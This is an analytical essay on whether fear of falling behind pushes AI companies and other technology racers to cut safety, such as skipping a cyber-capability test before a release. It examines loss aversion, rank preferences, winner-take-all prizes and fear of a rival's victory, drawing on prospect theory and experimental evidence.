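# Fear of falling behind and risk-taking in technology races

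## What the claim says, and four reasons a racer might take risks

Fear of falling behind is a common explanation for why companies and governments competing to develop a technology accept dangers they would refuse if they had no rival. For example, two companies might each be about to release a powerful AI model. The one behind needs ten more weeks, including six to test whether the model could help someone break into computer networks. Its rival will release in seven weeks. If the company behind skips the test, it can release first, in four weeks. Its managers know that the test might turn up something bad. If the explanation is right, they are more likely to skip it than they would be if they were ahead.

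People in the industry describe something close to this. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI progress. According to the statement, each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that government officials might also tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) use the phrase itself to mean that unsafe development becomes attractive to a player who is losing, even one with no general taste for risk, because it offers faster progress and a chance to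 recover.

This leaves open why being behind tempts people to take risks. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

### Terms

A race here is a contest in which being earlier or further along than rivals brings a reward of its own. Two firms that write unrelated software are not racing, even if both hurry. The leader is the racer who is ahead, and a laggard is anyone behind the leader.

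A company's absolute payoff is what it ends up with, such as its profit. Its relative payoff is how that compares with what its rivals end up with. A company that cares only about its absolute payoff can still care about its position in the race, as a model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows. Each of two firms earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is the firm's own technological capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β, with both above zero. With illustrative values of α = 2 and β = 1, the firm's profit falls by about 10 percent if only the rival advances by 0.1, and rises by about 10 percent if both do. The firm therefore has reason to watch its rival, even though it values being first only for the profit.

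A reference point is the outcome a person uses to judge whether a result is a gain or a loss. It is usually the status quo, but Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argued in *Goals as reference points* that a goal can also serve as one. Managers who planned to lead the market by spring may therefore experience a profitable second place as a loss.

Risks also differ in who they harm. A private risk falls only on the actor who takes it. Fernández Domingos and Han used this kind of risk in their experiment. So does the mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where a developer that ignores safety procedures may suffer a setback that wipes out only its own winnings. A shared risk falls on rivals and bystanders too. In Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any AI lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain. With three labs, each therefore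 takes into account only about a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

When others share the risk of a shortcut, a racer has more reason to take it, whether ahead or behind. This can lower safety even when no one is afraid, and the result is easily mistaken for an effect of fear.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the claim is an argument with five premises, though the last is really the conclusion:

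1. Actors judge outcomes partly by their relative position.
2. They believe that they are behind, or about to be.
3. Being behind makes risky options more attractive.
4. In this race, the risky option is less safety.
5. So fear of falling behind lowers safety.

Premise 1 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, position matters because something else depends on it, as profit does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Nearly every competing company satisfies the premise in this sense. On the strong reading, people value their position for its own sake. Only some of the motives below require the strong reading.

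Premise 2 is about belief, so a company that wrongly thinks a rival has overtaken it will act just as a real laggard would. The words "or about to be" mean that the premise also covers a leader who fears being caught. But premise 3 is only about being behind, and it is not obvious that a leader protecting its position will take the risks that a laggard might take to catch up. Anyone who uses the argument to explain a leader's behaviour also needs to show why a leader would take those risks.

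Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which is true only if the same racer finds the same risk more attractive when behind than when level or ahead. The familiar observation that competition erodes safety does not establish this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and yet keep similar relative positions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, get a similar result from a model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. In one version no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so no team can know that it is behind. The teams still cut safety if doing so improves their chances enough. Fudenberg and Koh also cite a tradition in economics of research races in which the laggard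 becomes discouraged. A discouraged laggard may well stop taking risks to catch up, and premise 3 would then be false for that racer.

Premise 4 is that the way to catch up is to be less careful. Modellers usually assume this. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a safe choice moves a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moves the player one and a half. Gan suggests that the trade-off might hold for AI because safety research, capability research and service to customers all use the same chips. But a company that is behind could take other risks, such as betting on an untried design, which might fail and cost only the company's own money. If bets like that are a better way to catch up, or if skipping a test saves only a few days, being behind could make a company bolder without making its product more dangerous.

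### Four motives

Suppose premise 3 is true of the company in the example. Why would it be?

One possible reason is that the racer's managers dislike losses. People often give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. Prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, adds that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. This second effect can make a gamble attractive to people who already see themselves as losing. Managers who had counted on first place and see themselves falling behind may therefore accept some chance of a far worse result to take a shortcut that might put them back in first.

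A racer might also take risks because they care about rank, which is called a positional preference. Such a racer would rather earn 80 while the rival earns 60 than earn 100 while the rival earns 120. This can be true even if they haven't missed a goal and their earnings don't depend on who finishes first.

A racer might also take risks because the winner takes the prize. Economists call a contest that pays by rank a tournament. If second place pays the same whether a company finishes a day or a year behind, a laggard loses little if a gamble fails and gains a lot if it succeeds, so the gamble can appeal to anyone who wants more money.

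Finally, the managers may expect a rival's victory to harm them or others they care about. This reason is prominent in what AI companies write about competition between states. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* holds that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the same reason for rejecting a halt to development. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", so he is considering both the prize and a rival's victory while writing about one company.

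Armstrong and colleagues use a number e, which they call enmity, for how much a team minds a rival's success. A team's own safe success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e. If a team must choose between letting a rival succeed safely, which is worth 1 − e, and finishing first itself with a risk r of disaster, which is worth 1 − r, it prefers to win whenever r is smaller than e. At an enmity of 0.1 it would accept a risk of almost 10 percent, and at an enmity of 1 it would accept nearly any risk. These teams are maximising expected utility, and the calculation doesn't require loss aversion or pride.

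But e combines two reasons a rival's win might be worth less to a team. The team might miss a prize, or the win might leave it worse off than if nobody had built the technology. The model can't separate these reasons because its payoffs don't include an outcome in which no one finishes.

Dislike of losses and care for rank are facts about how people value outcomes. They can explain what a company or a state does only if the people who decide on its behalf feel this way, and whether such feelings still influence decisions that involve committees and shareholders is a separate question. The winner's prize can motivate risk-taking without any unusual psychology. Expecting harm from a rival's win is a belief about the world, and it may be correct. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) even calls it rational for actors to dismantle safeguards when they perceive the geopolitical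 harm of coming second as infinite. That argument depends heavily on the actors' perception, which may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) serves an actor's own interest. It argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Someone can fear a rival's victory and still conclude that cutting safety is a bad response.

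### Offering the same shortcut four times

In the example, all four motives are reasons to skip the test, so an observer who sees the company skip it can't tell which motive led to the decision. In theory, a thought experiment could separate them by offering the company the same shortcut, with the same six weeks saved and the same danger, but removing one motive each time.

The first variation changes the company's own target and leaves the rival, the market and the stakes the same. The board had promised investors first place by spring, but now it announces that a release at any time this year will count as a success. Managers who were trying to avoid a loss no longer face one, so they should keep the test, while those with any of the other motives should still skip it. This separates the motives clearly only if the managers were judging success by the company's own target. If they judge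 it by the rival's position whatever the board announces, loss aversion and concern for rank become very hard to tell apart.

The next variation restores the target and hides the rival's standing. If the managers care about rank, a ranking that no one will ever learn should no longer motivate them. But hiding the rival's standing also keeps managers who want the prize from knowing whether they have to gamble. In a better version, an outside adviser tells the managers how much the shortcut would change their chance of the prize and the chance of harm from the rival, without revealing who is ahead. Even then, receiving the prize would reveal the ranking. Care for rank is probably the hardest of the four motives to isolate, because almost anything that depends on rank also reveals it.

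In the next offer the ranking is public again, but the companies have agreed in advance to split any extra profit from releasing first. This should lead prize-seekers to keep the test. Managers who want to be first for its own sake, or who dread what the rival would do with its lead, should still skip it. Loss-averse managers should also skip it if their target was first place, but perhaps not if it was a sum of money that the split now guarantees. The windfall clause is a real proposal of this kind, under which AI developers promise in advance to share exceptional profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses it using the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

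In the last offer, the winner keeps the whole prize and the rival's victory is harmless, for example because the rival is a trusted ally or an enforceable treaty stops it from using its lead against anyone. This removes the reason to skip the test only for managers who were acting to prevent harm. This offer and the shared prize are the relevant ones for Amodei's two concerns. Someone moved mainly by commerce would change course when the companies share the prize, while someone moved mainly by the prospect of authoritarian states building AI first would change course when the rival's victory is harmless.

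If the managers skip the test all four times, the motives could still matter, because two of them might each be sufficient. Managers who want the prize and also fear the rival will skip the test if only one of those reasons is removed, and run it only if both are. The managers may also skip it every time because they think the test is worthless, or because most of the danger falls on other people.

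The four offers also don't show how much of the blame belongs to each motive. Gan runs into this problem when separating the causes of racing in a model with three labs. Those labs go faster than they would under a common rule because they compete for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger it adds. In the version where development at full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, removing the competition first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap, so its share must be below 40 percent when it is removed second. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight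 against that danger. The four motives may well interact in a similar way, and then there would be no single correct figure for how much of the lost safety is due to each one.

Premise 3 is also assumed in the four offers, since all of them go to the company that is behind. Checking it would require offering the same shortcut to the company that is ahead. If that company's managers skip the test just as readily, the cause is the race in general or the shared danger, and being behind matters little.

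## Loss aversion: when losses make people cautious and when they make them gamble

Loss aversion alone makes people more cautious, although people usually use the term when they describe dislike of losses as a motive for skipping the test. A different part of prospect theory explains the gambling.

### How prospect theory values a gamble

Kahneman and Tversky first published the theory in 1979. In the revised version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, a gain or loss of x, measured from the reference point, has the value

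v(x) = x^α for gains
v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

When α is below 1, each further loss or gain matters less, an effect called diminishing sensitivity. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion, and at a λ of 2 a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both numbers by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and certain amounts over three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

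Someone with these values turns down an even bet on winning or losing 100. The win is worth about 58 to them and the loss about −129, so the bet is worth about −36 on average, which is less than the 0 they get by declining.

The same person might instead have to choose between losing 100 for certain and an even chance of losing 200 or nothing. The certain loss is worth about −129 to them. Losing 200 is worth about −238, so an even chance of it is worth half that, about −119. The person therefore gambles, even though the average loss is 100 either way.

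Diminishing sensitivity produces the gamble in this second choice, because losing 200 is less than twice as bad as losing 100. Loss aversion plays no part. Both options contain only losses, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels. Someone with a λ of 1, who isn't loss averse, would compare −58 with −53 and gamble too.

The two choices can also involve the same bet. Suppose someone has just lost 100 and hasn't got used to it. An even bet to win or lose 100 would leave them either back at zero or 200 down, while refusing it would leave them 100 down. They accept this bet, though they would reject it if they started from zero.

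These calculations leave out probability weighting, the theory's other main component. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little. Based on the value function alone, the person in the example would accept up to a 54 percent chance of losing 200 to avoid a certain loss of 100. With weighting included, Tversky and Kahneman put the figure at 64 percent, so weighting adds more to the person's willingness to gamble than diminishing sensitivity does.

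Weighting has the opposite effect when the danger is unlikely. The median student considered a 95 percent chance of losing $100 only as bad as a certain loss of $84, but a 5 percent chance as bad as a certain loss of $8. A company that is almost sure to finish second might therefore gamble to avoid it, yet worry more than the odds justify about a small chance that its untested model does great damage. It might instead ignore that chance. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people sometimes greatly overweight very small probabilities and sometimes neglect them.

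### What it means to be behind

We can apply the same numbers to the company deciding whether to skip its test. Suppose first place is worth 100 more than second, and a disaster would leave the company 100 worse off than second. If the managers run the test, they will certainly finish second, but if they skip it, they will finish first unless there is a disaster.

Managers who regard second place as normal see skipping the test as a chance to gain 100 and a risk of losing 100. They will skip it only if the probability of disaster is below 1/(1 + λ), or about 31 percent. Managers who regard first place as normal see running the test as a certain loss of 100, and they will skip it even if the probability of disaster is as high as 54 percent. Someone who maximised the average payoff would accept up to 50 percent in either case. With probability weighting, the two groups' thresholds move further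 apart, to roughly 21 and 64 percent.

Most of the difference between 31 and 54 percent arises because loss aversion no longer affects the calculation. Only the last four points come from a taste for gambling. Making the disaster ten times as bad lowers the thresholds to about 5.5 percent for managers who regard second place as normal, 12 percent for those who regard first place as normal, and 9 percent for someone who maximises the average.

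A leader that is used to its lead and sure of keeping it has a lot to lose, so loss aversion should make it careful. But a leader that expects a rival to overtake it within weeks may regard first place as normal and see that it will lose that place if it does nothing. Its managers then face the same choice between a certain loss and a gamble as managers who have already fallen behind. This extends the argument to leaders who fear being caught, whom premise 3 didn't cover by itself. The gamble is attractive because standing still counts as a loss, which can be true for a racer in any position.

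### The break-even effect

Someone who is 100 behind finds some gambles more tempting than others. Standing still is worth about −129.5 to them, and even-odds bets of different sizes compare with that as follows.

| Even bet on winning or losing | Possible results | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 or −150 | −127.7 |
| 100 | 0 or −200 | −119.1 |
| 150 | +50 or −250 | −129.4 |
| 200 | +100 or −300 | −141.5 |

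The best of these bets is the one that would exactly recover the loss if it won. A smaller bet would leave the person with a loss even if it won. A larger one could take them above zero, but loss aversion makes that gain count for less than the extra loss they risk to get it.

In 1990 the economists Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported experiments in which people made choices after winning or losing money. Those who had lost were especially drawn to gambles that offered a chance to win back their losses, which Thaler and Johnson called the break-even effect. Earlier losses could also make people less willing to take other risks. The value function alone doesn't explain that, since even the small bet in the table is slightly better than not betting. One explanation is that a loss hurts more when it follows another.

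Thaler and Johnson also found that people who had just won were sometimes more willing to gamble, as if they were playing with someone else's money. A company that took the lead last month may therefore be less careful than one that has held it for years.

In the running example, skipping the six-week test puts the company ahead of its rival. If the test took only two weeks, skipping it would still leave the company second, so the break-even effect would give its managers little reason to skip it. A prize that goes only to the winner would also give them little reason, since saving two weeks wouldn't win it. Telling these motives apart would require a target with no prize attached, such as an internal deadline that nobody outside the company knows about.

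### Which outcome counts as a loss?

So far the reference point has been an assumption. In a real race there are several candidates, and they lead to different predictions.

Suppose the company has been in second place for a year, its board has promised investors first place by spring, and its managers privately expect to stay second. If the managers judge by the status quo, finishing second is neither a gain nor a loss, and loss aversion is a reason to run the test. If they judge by the board's target or the rival's position, finishing second is a loss, and they may gamble.

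A fourth candidate for the reference point is the outcome the managers expected, an idea the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed into a theory in 2006. The managers in this company expected second place, so by this measure it is neither a gain nor a loss. News that a rival has pulled ahead should therefore tempt managers to gamble most while it is a surprise, and less once they have adjusted their expectations.

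Expectations can depend on plans, too. Managers who plan to skip the test expect to finish first, so running it would feel like a loss. If they plan to run it, they already expect to finish second, and doing so doesn't feel like a loss. Two companies in the same position might therefore stick to different plans.

This flexibility becomes a problem when someone chooses the reference point after seeing what the company did. They can say the managers were comparing themselves with the rival if the company skipped the test, or were content with the status quo if it ran the test. The explanation then fits any decision, so no decision could show that it's wrong.

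Researchers who study loss aversion have to choose a reference point, the result that separates a gain from a loss. Emami Namini and Kapoor (2025), in *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?*, studied how managers at two Canadian chain restaurants decided when to stop giving each waiter new customers. The restaurants posted their revenue and wage bill from the same day a year earlier and told everyone that the goal was to do better. Those figures were the natural reference point, but the data covered too short a period to use them, so the researchers used profit from the same day a week earlier. For separate interviews with restaurant owners and managers in the Netherlands, they used zero profit. Both choices are reasonable, but nobody knows whether the managers used the same reference points.

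A follow-up to the Dutch interviews, *Does loss aversion predict firm survival?* (2025), found that restaurants whose owners were loss averse were less likely to close over the next five years. About 22 percent of these restaurants closed, compared with 42 percent of the others. The paper explains that loss aversion could make owners either more or less likely to close, because an owner who sees closing as accepting a loss will carry on, while one who sees it as escaping further losses will quit. The difference may have other causes, and the paper doesn't claim that loss aversion made the restaurants survive.

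Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a reference point before looking at the decision. They can use a public target or an internal forecast if there is independent reason to think that managers cared about it. The theory then predicts more gambling just below that point than just above it, which could turn out to be false. Changing only the target, as in the first of the four offers, would be a stronger test.

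### How large is loss aversion?

Researchers also disagree about λ itself. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles, using data that ranged from laboratory experiments to stock prices and television game shows. They found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reports a median of 1.69 for the raw estimates, which is lower than the mean because some estimates are very high. About 94 percent of the raw estimates are above 1.

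Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got a much lower figure, 1.31, in a 2018 analysis. They used only published experiments that had bets mixing gains and losses and raw data they could reanalyse, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same model to all the data, whereas Brown and colleagues combined numbers that different researchers had calculated in different ways. The 19 estimates are easier to compare with one another, but they leave out most of the evidence.

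Neither approach can fully correct for experiments that asked leading questions, and Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argue that many did. A common method is to offer a list of bets with the same possible gain and increasingly large losses. In one list, the possible gain was always $100, and the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. No loss was larger than the gain, so people who cared more about gains had little opportunity to show it. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that someone answering at random would appear to have a λ of about 3.5.

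They then ran five studies, with 2,001 participants, in which the possible losses were spread evenly above and below the gain and the bets came in random order. In one of these, about 51 percent of participants accepted a hypothetical even bet on $6, while only 23 percent had accepted an even bet of that size in an earlier study with the lopsided list. In the balanced studies, loss aversion was weak when losses averaged $40 (mean λ of 1.16) and clearer when they averaged $100 (mean λ of 1.54).

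Emami Namini and Kapoor cite a 2023 study by Bleichrodt and L'Haridon that compared small stakes with stakes 200 times as large. It found loss aversion at both, but slightly less at the higher stakes. The enormous stakes in a technology race are therefore not enough reason to assume that loss aversion is stronger there.

In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) question whether most people are loss averse. They surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the US population and paid them according to their choices. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses. In one survey, 60 percent of respondents accepted a coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12, compared with only 28 percent of a group of students. Only 39 percent of the respondents preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, so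 a general fondness for gambling doesn't explain the result.

Loss aversion was more common among people who did well on tests of cognitive ability. Among respondents under 35 with a college education, 31 percent were loss tolerant, close to the figure for students. Managers of technology companies may resemble this group more than the general population. But loss-tolerant people held more of their assets in stocks and were more likely to have gambled recently, and people who start companies might share those tastes.

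In races, this dispute matters quite a lot for managers who regard second place as normal. In the earlier example, where a disaster is as large a loss as first place would be a gain, they would accept a probability of disaster of up to 34 percent with the mean λ from Brown and colleagues, and up to 43 percent with the figure from Walasek and colleagues. Managers who regard first place as normal would accept up to 54 percent whatever their λ, because λ cancels out. Evidence that λ is large therefore shows that people are cautious when they have something to lose, but not that they gamble when they are behind.

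Falling behind could have the opposite effect on people who are very loss tolerant. With a λ of 0.5, and α still at 0.88, a manager who regards second place as normal would accept up to a 67 percent probability of disaster. If the manager came to regard first place as normal, that limit would fall to 54 percent. Premise 3 would then be false for this manager, who takes the most risk when nothing feels like a loss. This may not be a rare case, since about a third of the respondents in the main survey by Chapman and colleagues had a λ below 0.57.

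### From managers to companies

Almost all of this evidence is about individuals making decisions alone. The restaurant study, published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2026, is useful because its subjects run businesses in a competitive industry. Emami Namini and Kapoor interviewed 107 owners and managers in Rotterdam and Utrecht about hypothetical business decisions with €200,000 at stake. The median λ was 1.6, and 74 percent had a λ above 1. A few extreme answers raised the mean to 10.1.

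More experienced owners and managers were also more loss averse, which counts against the idea that people become less loss averse through experience with competition. But the pattern may exist because loss-averse owners are more likely to stay in business. The study's questions also can't cleanly separate loss aversion from a general dislike of risk, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

Their analysis of the Canadian restaurants looks at what managers do at work, not just what they say. Managers reacted more strongly when the evening's expected profit was falling further below the previous week's than when it was rising further above it, and the authors estimate a λ of 4.2. The estimate rises to 9.5 on slow days, when fewer managers were on duty, while there is no sign of loss aversion on busy days. The authors suggest that people feel losses less when they share responsibility with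 a larger team.

If that is right, a large company with several layers of approval might be much less loss averse than the people who work there. But busy days also differ from slow ones in other ways. For example, customers are usually waiting for tables. The estimates are also fragile, because λ is the response to losses divided by the response to gains, and the response to gains is statistically indistinguishable from zero, both overall and on slow days. With a denominator that close to zero, a small error in it can change λ enormously.

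A more basic limitation for the question of races is that the restaurant model can't show whether managers who are behind become more willing to gamble. It has no diminishing sensitivity, meaning it assumes that each further dollar of loss matters as much as the last. The behavior it describes is closer to caution, since the managers responded to growing losses by winding down the evening's service. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence closer to the claim, a 1989 study by Wehrung in which experienced oil executives showed the same pattern of gambling as other people when faced with large losses, though these were hypothetical.

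A company has no single reference point. Its investors may compare its value with what they paid for their shares, while its chief executive may compare progress with a promised release date. The staff who run safety tests may expect every model to be tested, and so see an untested release as a loss. Which of these views affects the decision depends on who can approve a release and who can block it. Some scholars of international relations apply the theory to governments, where the same difficulty arises with even more people involved.

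Companies can also behave as if they were loss averse when nobody in them is. If managers lose their bonuses or jobs for missing a target, they have a financial reason to gamble when they are about to miss it, especially if they will lose no more for missing it badly than for missing it narrowly. Greater risk-taking just below a target therefore does not by itself show that managers are loss averse. The evidence for a psychological cause would be stronger if companies also took more risks just below targets that had no effect on anyone's pay or career.

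## Caring about rank rather than amount

Managers who dislike losses mind finishing second only if they see first place as normal. Other managers might mind finishing second whatever they had expected and however much money they made. According to *Priority and Position*, the opera singer Maria Callas demanded that any opera house pay her one dollar more than its next-highest-paid singer. The extra dollar can't have mattered much to her, but she cared about being the best paid, which is a positional preference.

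A simple way to write such a preference is

U = f(x) + g(k)

where x is the amount a person receives and k is the number of rivals who receive less. Both f and g increase. The racer in the first section would accept 80 instead of 100 to finish ahead of a rival. If f(x) is simply x, being ahead of the rival must be worth more than 20 to that racer.

### Envy, losses and what rank buys

Envy is narrower than a positional preference. A tie would end an envious manager's suffering over a rival's lead, but a manager who cares about rank would still want to be ahead.

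Loss aversion looks very similar to caring about rank when managers use a rival's result as their reference point. But loss-averse managers mind every dollar by which they trail, so cutting the gap from $50 to $10 helps them even if they stay second. A manager who only wants to be first gains nothing from the smaller gap.

People may also want a high rank for the benefits it brings. If the best engineers will only join the leading company, managers have a reason to want their company to lead even if they don't care about rank itself. To test whether people value rank for its own sake, researchers have to remove those benefits.

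In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. They were more likely to choose ranking above others when the question was about attractiveness or intelligence, and less likely when it was about vacation time.

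These answers show that many people find it reasonable to give up income for position, but not how many would actually give up $50,000 a year. Some respondents may also have been thinking of what a high relative income buys, such as a house in the best neighborhood, despite the instruction about prices. The question can't separate concern for rank from envy, because it changes both the order and the size of the gap. Both incomes are also certain, so the question doesn't test willingness to take risks.

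According to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the same researchers found in 2005 that health and safety were among the areas where people cared least about rank. If managers feel the same way about their products, they will care more about having the most capable model than about having the safest. This is a guess, because the survey wasn't about companies.

### When caring about rank makes a gamble attractive

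Caring about rank isn't enough to make someone gamble, because a gamble can lower their rank as well as raise it. Whether the gamble is attractive depends on how many rivals are just above and just below them, and on which ranks matter.

Suppose seven people have 110, 92, 88, 86, 84, 80 and 62. One of them can take an even bet to win or lose 20, while the others' amounts stay the same. The bet doesn't change the average amount, so if f(x) is x, only rank affects the decision. The table shows what four of the seven would do if every place were worth the same, if only first place mattered, and if only avoiding last place mattered.

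| Amount now | Rank after winning | Rank after losing | Every place counts | Only first counts | Only avoiding last counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (first) | first | second | refuse | refuse | indifferent |
| 92 (second) | first | sixth | refuse | accept | indifferent |
| 80 (sixth) | second | last | accept | indifferent | refuse |
| 62 (last) | sixth | last | accept | indifferent | accept |

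The person with 80 has four rivals within reach above and only one below. If each place is worth 4, the bet is worth 6 to them on average. The person with 92 has one rival within reach above and four below, so the same bet is worth −6 to them. But if only first place matters, the person with 92 loses nothing by falling to sixth and should accept. Someone who also dislikes uncertainty about the amount would accept only if the expected benefit to their rank outweighed that dislike.

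Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, studied the same effect in a large population. In the simplest case, which appears in an earlier version of Robson's paper (1990), a person with wealth w has utility

V(w) = u(w) + αF(w)

where F(w) is the share of people who are poorer and α is the importance of status. Small fair bets are attractive where V curves upwards, which means where

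u″(w) + αf′(w) > 0.

The first term is negative because people dislike risk to their wealth. In the second term, f(w) measures how many people have wealth close to w, so f′(w) is positive when more people are just above w than just below it.

If most people are bunched around one level of wealth, the condition can hold only below that level. The people who gamble are therefore poorer than this group, but they aren't the very poorest, who in this version dislike risking their wealth too much to gamble. Their gambling also harms others, because anyone who moves up in rank pushes someone else down, an effect called a positional externality.

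Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, objects that earlier models of status predict the most risk-taking among people in the middle, while evidence from sport and finance suggests that people at the back take more risks. In his model, people with different amounts of wealth can gamble before competing for rewards of different sizes, such as levels of status. They compete by spending part of what they then have, and the best performer gets the largest reward. If wealth and rewards are equally spread out, and people value the two in the same way, the poorest gamble. They expect the worst rewards, so moving up is worth a lot to them.

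Hopkins finds that people gamble more when rewards are more unequal, and less when starting wealth is more unequal. Unequal rewards make moving up a place more valuable, while unequal wealth makes rivals harder to overtake. This suggests that concern for status would lead to the most gambling in a close race where first place brings far more prestige than second.

In a race between only two companies, the laggard can't drop any lower and the leader can't rise any higher. If their managers care about rank, the laggard has a reason to take any gamble that might put it ahead, while the leader has a reason to avoid any gamble that might lose it the lead. Premise 3 then holds without loss aversion, at least for gambles large enough to change the order. But if a third company is close behind, the laggard has a place to lose and may become more careful. As with loss aversion, a leader about to be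 overtaken has the same reason to gamble as a laggard.

### Gambling from last place

In *Last-Place Aversion*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013) tested whether people gamble more when they are last, even if rank brings no reward. They put 84 people into groups of six. In each of nine rounds, a computer randomly assigned the members of each group different balances, from $1.75 to $3.00 in 25-cent steps, and showed everyone the ranking. Each person then chose between a certain 13 cents and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of winning 50 cents and a 25 percent chance of losing $1. The gamble pays 12.5 cents on average, almost the same as the certain option. Participants used screen names and sat in separate booths, which made it hard to gain a reputation from a high rank.

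Overall, people chose the gamble 59 percent of the time. Those in last place chose it about 13 percentage points more often than those in the top four places, and those in fifth place did not differ from the top four. This is the opposite of the pattern in earlier experiments without ranking, where people usually took more risks when they had more money.

Loss aversion might explain the result if people in last place felt they were losing. They had less than the group average, and many had ranked higher in the previous round. Kuziemko and colleagues adjusted for each of these separately, and the last-place effect was still 12.5 points after the first adjustment and 11 after the second. The evidence is weaker against the possibility that people gamble slightly more with each place they fall. When the researchers adjusted for that, the effect was about 10 points, and chance alone would produce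 one at least that large about 11 percent of the time.

The same researchers also tested how much people mind dropping in rank when no gambling is involved. They gave 42 people, again in groups of six, from $1 to $6 each, with neighboring ranks a dollar apart. Most participants then had to give an extra $2 to either the person just above them or the person just below. Giving it to the person below meant falling behind that person. Participants gave the money to the lower-ranked person 75 percent of the time overall, but less than 60 percent when they were second to last. A version with 72 people in groups of eight produced a similar pattern.

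The original version of this giving experiment has not replicated well. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) repeated 18 experiments and found a significant result in the original direction for 11 of them. The *Last-Place Aversion* entry in FORRT's online record of replications lists the attempt to repeat the work of Kuziemko and colleagues as a failure. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020) also found no last-place aversion when they repeated the giving game in *Last word not yet spoken*.

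Martinangeli and Windsteiger did find it when they let people keep the same rank in every round. They also found that people at most ranks disliked letting someone below overtake them. In the working paper version of *Last Word Not Yet Spoken*, they say they have found and corrected a possible reason for the earlier failure, presumably the constant reshuffling of ranks. This is plausible, since people may not care much about a rank they will hold for only a few minutes. Companies usually keep their positions for longer.

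But the positive result needs to be replicated. Martinangeli and Windsteiger collected a second wave of data a year later, only for the versions with fixed ranks. If they did this because of the first results, the finding is more likely to be due to chance.

The gambling result matters more for races, but these replications probably didn't test it. Martinangeli and Windsteiger studied only the giving game. The 2016 replication probably did too, because otherwise Martinangeli and Windsteiger's study could hardly explain why that replication failed. The evidence that people gamble more in last place therefore still comes from the original experiments, which had modest samples and stakes of a dollar or less.

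### The attraction of first place

Kuziemko and colleagues found no sign that people gambled to reach first place, but other researchers found a strong attraction to it when they asked over 3,000 people about imaginary contests. In the largest survey, 1,960 people imagined competing against five others to take the most steps in a month or solve the most puzzles in ten minutes, with no prizes and an anonymous leaderboard.

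Participants chose between a guaranteed rank, such as second, and a gamble between first and last. The researchers varied the odds until each participant found the two about equally good. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed second place and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of first and a 40 percent chance of last, then second place is worth 0.6 to them on a scale where last is 0 and first is 1.

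The averages in the largest survey imply values of about 0.57 for second place and 0.22 for fifth. Moving from second to first was therefore worth about 0.43, roughly twice as much as moving from last to fifth. The answers also implied that 79 percent of participants would rather have an even chance of first or third than a certain second place, and that 72 percent would rather have a certain fifth place than an even chance of fourth or last.

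These values don't fit what people did in the gambling experiment. If the other balances stayed the same, a person in second place who gambled would have a 75 percent chance of moving up to first and would otherwise fall to last. On the scale above, that gamble is worth 0.75, compared with 0.57 for staying second. The person in first place could only stay there or drop to near the bottom. People with these values should therefore gamble much more in second place than in first, but Kuziemko and colleagues found similar rates at both ranks.

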